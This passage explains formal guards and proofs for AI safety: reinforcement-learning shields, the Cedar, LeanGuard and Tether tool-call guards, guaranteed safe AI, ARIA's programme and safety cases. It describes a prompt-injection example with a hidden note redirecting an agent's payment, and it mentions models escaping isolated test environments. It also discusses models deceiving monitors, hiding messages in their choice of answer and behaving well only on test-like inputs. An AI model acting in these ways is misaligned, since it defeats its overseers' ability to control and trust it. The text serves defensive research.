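Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. Once closed, it must stay closed for three seconds, in which up to 3 litres can flow out. A tank with 3 litres could run dry, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. Between 4 and 93 litres, the shield enforces only the three-second rule. The full game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

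A shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions to choose from, or it can check each action the learner chooses and replace the forbidden ones. Replacement also works for a learner that has already been trained without a shield. The shield then has to stay in place, because the learner may keep choosing forbidden actions.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove by hand, without a theorem prover, that the learner and the shield together never break the rule if the environment does only what the model allows. They also prove that the shield always leaves at least one action available, and that it forbids an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model.

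The proof makes no assumption about how the learner chooses. Like the oracle in Moore's proof about two clocks, the learner can be any source of choices, including a huge neural network or a random number generator.

The assumption about the environment is much stronger. In the game, the system wins automatically if the environment does something outside the model, so the theorem then guarantees nothing. For example, if high pressure pushed 3 litres per second through the valve, the shield would still permit opening it when the tank held 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank would have to hold 102.

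In simulations of a robot, a car, a submarine game and the tank, the shielded learners followed their rules and did at least as well at their tasks as unshielded ones. Without a shield, the car was still crashing into walls at the end of the simulation. But simulations are an easy case, because their programmers know everything that can happen in them. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that generates the model directly from a simulated environment, but for a real tank, someone has to find out how fast water can flow in.

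### Checking an agent's tool calls

Language-model agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as "refund $80 on order 17". A guard can check each call before the tool runs. Unlike a shield, the guard often doesn't need to look ahead, because refusing a refund leaves everything as it was. In the tank, even doing nothing can cause an overflow.

The guard does need a precise policy. Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed a language called Cedar for rules about who may do what in an application. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, explain that each request names a principal (who is asking), an action and a resource, along with a context that can include details such as the time. Each rule permits or forbids the requests that meet its conditions, and the decision for a request q is

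allow(q) = (at least one permit rule applies to q) and (no forbid rule applies to q)

Suppose one rule permits a support agent to issue refunds below $100, and another forbids refunds on accounts under investigation. An $80 refund goes through unless the account is under investigation. A $120 refund fails because no rule permits it.

AWS modelled the core of Cedar in the prover Lean. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) lists seven properties proved about this model. For example, a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule, and the order of the rules makes no difference. The model has 1,673 lines, while the program that makes the real decisions is separate and has 15,693 lines of Rust. No proof connects the two, so AWS runs both on millions of random inputs every day and compares the results. Work on the proofs exposed 4 bugs, and testing exposed another 21, including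 some in the code that reads rules, which has no Lean model.

Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error, for instance by referring to a field that does not exist. A misspelt name could therefore disable a prohibition. To prevent this, a validator checks the rules in advance against a list of the application's fields and actions. AWS has proved that rules the validator accepts cause no errors of this type.

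The proofs cover the Cedar language but not the rules a company writes in it. To check those rules, Cedar has a tool that translates them into formulas for an SMT solver, which can search for a request on which two versions of a policy disagree. In an example by Cutler and colleagues, a rule rewritten to stop interns from creating task lists also stops them from viewing their own, and the solver finds a request that reveals the mistake.

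AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) announced a service in December 2025 that checks agents' tool calls against Cedar rules. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced its full release in March 2026. A gateway intercepts each call and blocks it unless a rule permits it. Customers can write their rules in English, and the service converts them to Cedar. If the conversion changes a rule's meaning, the gateway will enforce the wrong rule.

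### A guard with a memory

Cedar keeps no record of earlier calls. LeanGuard, written in Lean by Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (*LEANGUARD*, 2026), also allows rules about the past, such as "the agent must look up an order before changing it". It permits a call only if at least one permit applies, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies and no rule causes an error. A rule that causes an error therefore blocks the call, whereas Cedar would ignore that rule.

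In one example, a customer wants to exchange an item, and a note hidden in a tool's output tells the agent to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard blocks the tool call because the card is not on the customer's account and the customer has not confirmed the exchange. The agent cannot get around this by claiming the customer agreed, because LeanGuard accepts confirmation only from a separate trusted screen.

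Sankar and colleagues proved that every call LeanGuard allows satisfies the policy, whose meaning is defined separately in temporal logic, a logic for statements about the order of events. The agent therefore cannot do anything the policy forbids, as long as the guard's information about the outside world is accurate and every call that matters passes through the guard.

They tested LeanGuard with five language models on simulated customer-service tasks and on a separate set of attacks. In the table, the first row gives totals for all five models together, and the percentages are averages over the five. The guard in these tests explains to the agent why it blocked a call:

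| Test | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service: forbidden calls carried out | At least 33 | 0 |
| Customer service: tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Customer service: runs in which a language model found a breach of the written policy | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| Attack tests: success of direct attacks | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Attack tests: success of attacks hidden in data the agent reads | 22.3% | 3.8% |
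| Attack tests: harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The first row is zero by design, because a forbidden call here means one that LeanGuard's own policy rejects. The third row better shows how well the guard enforces what the company wants. About two thirds of the breaches remained, partly because LeanGuard's rules cover only the part of the written policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. This measure is rough, because the judge was one of the tested models.

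The last row shows that the agents could not complete most of the harmless tasks in the attack tests, because they had permission to read data but not to change it. That restriction probably also accounts for much of the drop in successful attacks, so these figures are weak evidence of how a guard would perform if it let agents do their normal work.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that simple checks can increase task success, rather than reduce it, by blocking a mistaken change that would have made the task impossible to finish. Sankar and colleagues also tried replacing blocked calls, much as a shield does. If an agent tries to spend 70 units when an account has 40 left in its budget, Lean can search for a permitted amount, such as 40, and prove that the policy allows it. This worked for 88 of 252 calls that LeanGuard had blocked because of a value in them. The search ran only on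 recorded calls, and someone has to define in advance which changes would still serve the user's purpose.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

An agent allowed to refund up to $99 at a time can still pay out $800 in ten refunds of $80. A guard can catch this only if it keeps a record of earlier refunds. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, which extends Cedar with rules about sequences of calls. InfoQ (2026) points out that such rules are meaningless without a trustworthy record of events. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an attacker may be able to write into that record.

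Files make the problem harder, because an agent can move information between them before sending it anywhere. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, address this with a guard for agents that type commands into a computer. Tether gives each file a label, such as "public" or "sensitive", and updates the labels as information moves. Suppose that only public files may leave the computer:

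| Step | Label of the report before the step | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload a status report | Public | Allowed |
| 2. Copy a sensitive inventory over the report | Public | Allowed, and the report becomes sensitive |
| 3. Upload the report again | Sensitive | Blocked |

The commands in steps 1 and 3 are identical, so no rule about the command alone could treat them differently. The label would also follow the inventory through any number of intermediate copies.

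The text of a command often doesn't show what it will do, since a short command can start a long program. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable layer on top of the file system, holds back its network requests and records what it does. It then translates the record into a few abstract actions, such as "copy" and "upload", and makes the changes permanent only if the policy allows every action.

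Sistla and colleagues used Lean to prove seven properties of their policy for action sequences of any length. One is that information labelled "secret" never leaves the local machines. The proofs are about abstract actions, so they rely on an unproved translation of recorded events into those actions, which random tests check. The trusted base also includes the operating system and the tools that isolate and record each command.

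Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents, some with an attack and some without. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a monitor from Anthropic in which a language model judges each command:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, standard settings | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, with Tether's policy in its instructions | 89.2% | 3.5% |

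The perfect score is based only on runs in which Tether could follow every action. Tether's developers had also refined the policy using runs from the same benchmarks, so a new set of attacks would be a harder test.

The 4.7% false alarm rate is also a bigger problem than it looks, because attacks are rare in ordinary use. If one run in a thousand contained an attack, a guard with these rates would block that run and about 46 harmless ones. Of the 74 false alarms, 50 were for changes to protected files that the task had not called for, which a user might want to stop anyway. Another 17 came from commands such as a search through all files, which opens secret files along with the rest, so Tether has to treat the secret files as read by the agent.

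### What a guard cannot see

A guard can enforce a rule only if it can observe everything the rule depends on. It can check a refund rule based on the amount and the account, but nobody has a formula for whether a customer deserves a refund. An agent with permission to edit a program could also insert a deliberate flaw, and Tether would allow it because both the file and the type of change are permitted. Sistla and colleagues count 28% of the runs in one of their benchmarks and 22% in the other as cases where understanding the agent's behaviour requires judging content. No formal monitor can do this. They suggest adding a language model for such cases, but then the guarantee depends on that model's judgement.

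Guards of this kind also monitor only one run at a time, so they cannot precisely enforce the requirement that an agent's visible behaviour not depend on a secret. That requirement is about how two runs compare, as are the processor contracts that rule out Spectre. Guards can prevent a forbidden event but cannot make an agent finish its work, and a guard that blocks every action still satisfies every prohibition.

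The policy can be wrong, and *NOMOS* (2026) notes that a guard without judgement will enforce the policy's defects exactly as written. For example, the rule that permits refunds of less than $100 also permits a refund of −$500. If the payment tool accepts negative amounts, the agent can charge the customer $500. This is the same kind of failure as the incomplete specifications of VIPER and IronFleet, and a proof that the guard applies its rules correctly cannot reveal the error.

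Finally, a guard controls only the actions that pass through it. AWS says its enforcement covers all tool traffic that goes through the gateway. If an agent can also run its own programs, one of them might contact a server directly. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) extends checks to information passed between agents, but these checks also work only for events that the system records.

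The software that isolates the agent must close every other route, and the guard's theorem assumes that it does. In 2026, agents under test reached outside systems from environments that their developers had thought were isolated. A guard's proof can remain valid in such a case, just as the proof about the water tank would if the tank overflowed. Even with every route closed, the theorem covers only the agent's actions. Proving anything about their effects would require a model of the world beyond the guard.

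## Guaranteed safe AI: the proposal to prove AI agents safe

Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" want to prove claims about the effects of an AI agent's actions by giving the prover a mathematical model of the world in which the agent acts.

### Machines that demand a proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed an early and very ambitious version of the idea. They want people to be able to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals people at most intellectual work, even if it is hostile. They argue that people could use the work of an AI system they don't trust, as long as a proof of safety comes with it. No machine, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem in a sound logic, and checking a proof takes little computation even when finding it was very hard.

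The main building block is proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program arrives with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro extend this to physical actions. They propose "provable contracts", in which secure hardware allows an action only after checking that it complies with a formal rule. For example, if a terrorist group used AI to design a virus, ordered its DNA and tried to spread it by drone, none of the design program, the DNA synthesizer or the drone would work without a proof of safety.

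Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs in such machines will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Networks would learn useful algorithms, and other tools would turn these into ordinary code with proofs. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case where an automated tool extracted an addition algorithm from a trained network and wrote it in Python. His group then used Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. But addition has a short algorithm and an obvious specification, and much of what a language model does may have neither.

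### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a broader framework. Its seventeen authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Clark Barrett, who also worked on Reluplex. A guaranteed safe system has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
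- The verifier produces a guarantee that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof that a violation is impossible, but it can also be an upper limit on the probability of one. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
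|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Causal models from machine learning, tested against models that people made | Rules in plain language that an AI system interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few simple properties | Random tests built from templates |
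| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic, with neural networks to recognize some human concepts | An automatic search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI wrote and people audited | A search that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
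| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be 0 |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. Level 9 covers formal proofs, because people need to understand only the small program that checks them. The six-million-step FM9001 proof would be at this level.

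A strong verifier can't make up for a doubtful world model. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that a plan is safe for n steps according to the model. The probability that the plan is safe in reality is then at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a million, this is 99.9% for a thousand steps but only 37% for a million. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest verifying a system for a limited period, after which it must be verified again or switch to a safe mode. They also want monitors that compare the model's predictions with what happens. The value of ε has to come from experience because it cannot be proved.

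People's behaviour is especially hard to predict. The world model can list a set of things a person might do, without assigning them probabilities, and the specification must then hold for all of them. Moore's oracle handled uncertain readings in the same way.

### The same parts in the older proofs

The FM8501 and biphase mark proofs already contain the framework's parts, although neither concerns AI:

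| Part | FM8501 | Biphase mark |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The instruction set, as soft-int defines it | The receiver recovers the message m |
| System | The implementation model, big-machine-int | The functions send and recv |
| World model | The memory and the signals that reach the processor from outside | The function async, the oracle and the limits on the two clocks |
| Verifier | Nqthm | Nqthm |

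The FM8501's world model is small because its specification covers only the machine's contents. The biphase mark proof is closer to guaranteed safe AI because its theorem depends on how clocks and wires behave. Moore needed only a generous limit on how far the clock rates differ, not the exact rates. But his model was not fully cautious, because it left out noise on the wire.

If the verifier checks each output, guaranteed safe AI does not need an implementation model of the AI. The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, just as Lean can check a proof written by a language model. Checking each output requires a new proof for every plan the AI proposes, whereas Hunt proved his theorem once for a whole design.

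### Screening an order for DNA

Laboratories order DNA by sending a company the sequence they want, and someone could use this service to obtain parts of a dangerous virus. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI system that would verify that each order's risk of harmful use is below a fixed limit.

The easiest specification is a list of forbidden sequences. If x is an order and H the list, it is

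allow(x) implies that no sequence in H occurs in x

Engineers could verify a program for this with existing tools because both the order and the list are strings of letters. The proof needs no model of biology, but it doesn't protect against a virus that isn't on the list.

Nora Ammann, one of the framework's authors, sketches a more general test in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). It relies on the fact that a virus has to enter human cells to infect a person, for which one of its proteins must interact with a protein on the cell's surface. The three parts would be roughly as follows:

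- Specification: nothing made from the ordered DNA can get into a human cell.
- World model: for every protein the DNA codes for and every protein on the surface of human cells, a range for how strongly the two can interact. The model covers only a tiny patch of the cell's surface, with a radius of 100 nanometres.
- Proof: for every pair, even the strongest interaction in the range is too weak to let the virus in.

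If the model gives probabilities instead, the limits for the pairs add up. Suppose an order codes for 10 proteins and there are 5,000 surface proteins, making 50,000 pairs. If each pair has a probability of at most q of allowing entry, the probability that any of them does is at most 50,000·q, whether or not the pairs are independent. To keep this bound below one in a thousand, q must be below one in 50 million. Researchers could hardly establish such a small number by repeating experiments, so it would have to come from a very reliable theory of how proteins interact.

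A cautious model would also reject many useful orders. Ammann accepts that her test would rule out some gene therapies, and many drugs also bind to proteins on the surface of cells. She therefore suggests finding an antibody against each potentially dangerous protein and refusing an order only when no antibody exists. Hospitals would need to be able to make the antibodies quickly, and a monitoring system would have to look for the proteins in environmental samples. Safety would then depend on how well public health services work, which the proof about the order does not cover. Ammann says the plan is too hard for current technology.

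The specification also leaves out some kinds of harm. A toxin that damages cells from outside would pass a test for entry into cells, although Dalrymple and colleagues want their screening system to reject toxins too.

### Defining harm

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is a vague concept. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person's life, and people disagree about borderline cases. One can replace harm with something measurable, but a powerful system may then find ways to satisfy the measure while doing damage.

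Software raises the same difficulty. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critical article by Andrew Dickson, considers a program that sends a series of harmless-looking requests to someone else's database and happens to trigger an unknown bug. A proof can show that the program behaves as intended, but proving that it never damages anything else would require a specification that describes every way other systems can go wrong.

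Ammann replies that engineers don't need a general definition of harm. They can specify which states a particular system must avoid, such as a power grid frequency outside set limits. They can also pair an advanced controller with a simple backup. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety. This condition is easier to define, and the verifier can recheck it every few steps. If the next steps might make recovery impossible, the backup takes over.

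This answers the objection for machines with measurable limits, and shielding already works in a similar way. But Ammann concedes that formally specifying safety for a chatbot seems intractable. A commenter on her reply asks how anyone could specify that an AI system must not exploit human psychology. Ammann cites this same danger as a reason to keep such systems contained. She can avoid having to specify it by limiting the AI to tasks with checkable answers, but this excludes much of what people now use language models for.

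### How accurate the model has to be

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues, much as Fetzer did, that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to check its software, but nobody had proved that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for around a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

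He considers DNA screening far harder. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says that the biological proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

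Supporters reply that the model can be imprecise as long as it is sound. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is sound if the temperature stays below 50, even if nobody can predict its exact value. This is why Ammann's test checks whether proteins can interact instead of simulating the illness. Martinez Suñe adds that the specification can allow a small probability of harm, so the framework does not depend on a failure rate of 0%, contrary to Dickson's claim. He is right about the 2024 framework, but Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro better. They write that an AI system "can't do what's provably impossible", without mentioning that the proof might rest on a wrong model.

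One critic replied to Ammann that it is "risible" to claim that anyone can find sound models precise enough to be useful. The critic also argued that a system with a real guarantee would not need monitoring. The second argument is weak because monitoring tests the assumptions behind a proof, as Intel's full-chip simulations did.

The doubt about precision is more serious. A model that allows any temperature between absolute zero and a million degrees is sound but useless, and neural network verifiers often fail because their bounds are true but too loose. Ammann mentions a Google DeepMind table tennis robot that learned in a simulation with a simple model of the bat's rubber and could beat most human players. This shows that a simple model can be useful, but the model had no proven limit on its error, so the example does not show that a useful model can also be sound.

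In the comments on Dickson's article, Omohundro also argues that physicists already know the laws behind all everyday phenomena. But as another commenter points out, engineers still need experiments because nobody can calculate most large-scale behaviour from those laws. Omohundro adds that people don't have to verify arbitrary systems because they can design new ones to be verifiable, as Hunt did with the FM8501's arithmetic unit. For DNA screening, however, engineers can redesign the synthesizer but not the human body.

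Supporters have shown that a model does not need to be complete, but they have not shown that a sound and useful model exists for the dangers they care about most. Ammann says the approach is best suited to fields that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

### Knowing that this is the machine in the proof

Dickson asks how the owner of a DNA synthesizer with a valid proof of safety would know that the proof describes that particular machine, which could have a hidden circuit or a manufacturing defect. Checking might involve taking the machine apart. Someone using a chatbot on a distant server cannot inspect anything. This weakens one of the promised benefits, that companies or countries that distrust each other could rely on the same proof.

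Ammann answers that cryptography can tie a proof to a particular system and show that nobody has altered either. This would require secure hardware to hold the secret keys. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest sensors that erase the keys when someone tampers with the device. They mention that attackers have already broken formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware.

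Cryptography solves part of the problem by letting a remote user check a signature without seeing the machine. But the user still has to trust that the secure hardware keeps its key secret and reports accurately on the rest of the machine. Ammann accepts that this hardware must be free of tampering. Engineers can examine one small component more thoroughly than a whole data centre, but Dickson is right that somebody must inspect it. VIPER's users also had to trust that the chip matched its description, though nobody was trying to deceive them.

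### Proofs about large networks

For large language models, supporters mainly propose checking the outputs instead of proving anything about the network. If an AI system produces a schedule for power stations, the verifier only has to show that the schedule keeps the grid within its limits.

A controller that reacts many times a second needs a proof that covers all of its reactions in advance. Let x be the difference, in hertz, between a grid's frequency and its target, and suppose x must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. In a simple model, the controller halves the difference each second, while changes in demand add or subtract up to 0.1. If x is within the limits now, then a second later it is at most

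0.5/2 + 0.1 = 0.35

in either direction, so by induction it stays within the limits forever. The range from −0.5 to 0.5 is a certificate: once someone has proposed it, checking a single step is enough to prove safety for all time. If a neural network is the controller, a verifier has to show that no x in the range leads outside it in the next step. With one variable this is easy. A whole grid has far more, and a suitable region may be too complicated for a person to write down. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), suggests training another network to find it. The verifier would then have to check both networks, and the difficulties with image classifiers suggest that this won't always work.

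Even if a verifier checks every output, a hostile AI system could hide a message in its choice among several safe answers. If 1,024 schedules are acceptable, choosing one of them can convey 10 bits. In a reply, Ammann proposes that the verifier also require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system could then only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical problems have a single acceptable solution, but engineers can add requirements that leave only one, for example by asking for the cheapest safe schedule and adding a rule for ties.

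Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would help find proofs, but he expected major help with models and specifications to come only from AI far beyond human level, when it would be too late. Progress on proofs has favoured the supporters. Ammann pointed to scores on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, which rose from 26% to 63% in a year, and language models have since become much better at proving programs correct. There is much less evidence of progress on modelling. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and look for surprising cases while people audit the result, but a draft model of a virus still needs data that biologists don't have.

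### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious and risky research, has supported this approach since 2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Dalrymple was its first director. He wanted to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. The plan had three parts, and two of them changed completely:

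| Part | Original plan | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs | Expanded to cover software, hardware and other fields |
| Machine learning | A dedicated team to develop AI for this way of working | Cancelled in 2025, with £18 million moved to the tools |
| Applications | Physical systems such as energy grids and supply chains | Second phase cancelled, and cybersecurity made the first priority |

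In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a November 2025 interview, Dalrymple explains that commercial models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon acquire most of the abilities that the machine-learning team was supposed to develop, and he would probably have rejected all the applicants. Ammann, who has since replaced him as director, gives a second reason in her May 2026 programme thesis, which is that an international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely to arrive in time. ARIA adds that the original plan had wrongly assumed that developers might not release dangerous AI openly.

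These changes shift the programme's aim as well as its budget. It began as a way to control powerful AI agents, but its first priority is now to have AI agents write and verify software that can resist attacks, including those by other AI systems. This is much closer to what verification has already achieved. In HACMS, an earlier American programme, verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. In 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

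The tools are meant for many AI agents working at once. One design goal is a database that stores a theorem only with a valid proof, so agents can build on each other's results without trusting each other. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the proofs, people will have to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions.

The results so far are mostly groundwork. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and chose promising uses for AI. In a call that closed in July 2026, ARIA offered to fund teams to build verified security components and others to try to break them. ARIA's descriptions of the programme up to mid-2026 do not include an AI agent operating under the kind of safety guarantee ARIA originally set out to demonstrate. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

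### Safety cases

Developers who can't prove that a system is safe can instead make a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies became interested in them. A safety case breaks a main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence, which can include proofs, test results and expert judgement.

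OpenAI's measures of August 2026 show what evidence a safety case for an AI agent might use. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal tests, the company tightened its controls on models' isolation, network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned training run of one type. A safety case for such a model might claim that the model can't cause damage outside the company, and support this by claiming that the isolation holds and that a monitor would catch an escape in time.

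The numbers in such an argument depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook, such as whether failures are independent. Suppose the isolation fails in one run in a thousand, and the monitor misses one escape in a thousand. If the two failures are independent, an unnoticed escape happens in one run in a million. But a model skilled enough to break out may also be good at deceiving the monitor. In the worst case, every escape goes unnoticed, so the rate is one run in a thousand.

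Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This overstates the evidence, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of covering a million miles without failing. Reaching 95% confidence in that bound would take about three million miles without a failure, and even then the result would apply only to similar driving conditions.

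A proof can replace the evidence for one part of the argument, such as the claim that a guard enforces its rules, while tests support the rest. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend combining methods, but they doubt that tests alone will be enough for very capable systems, because a model could behave well only when its inputs look like test inputs.
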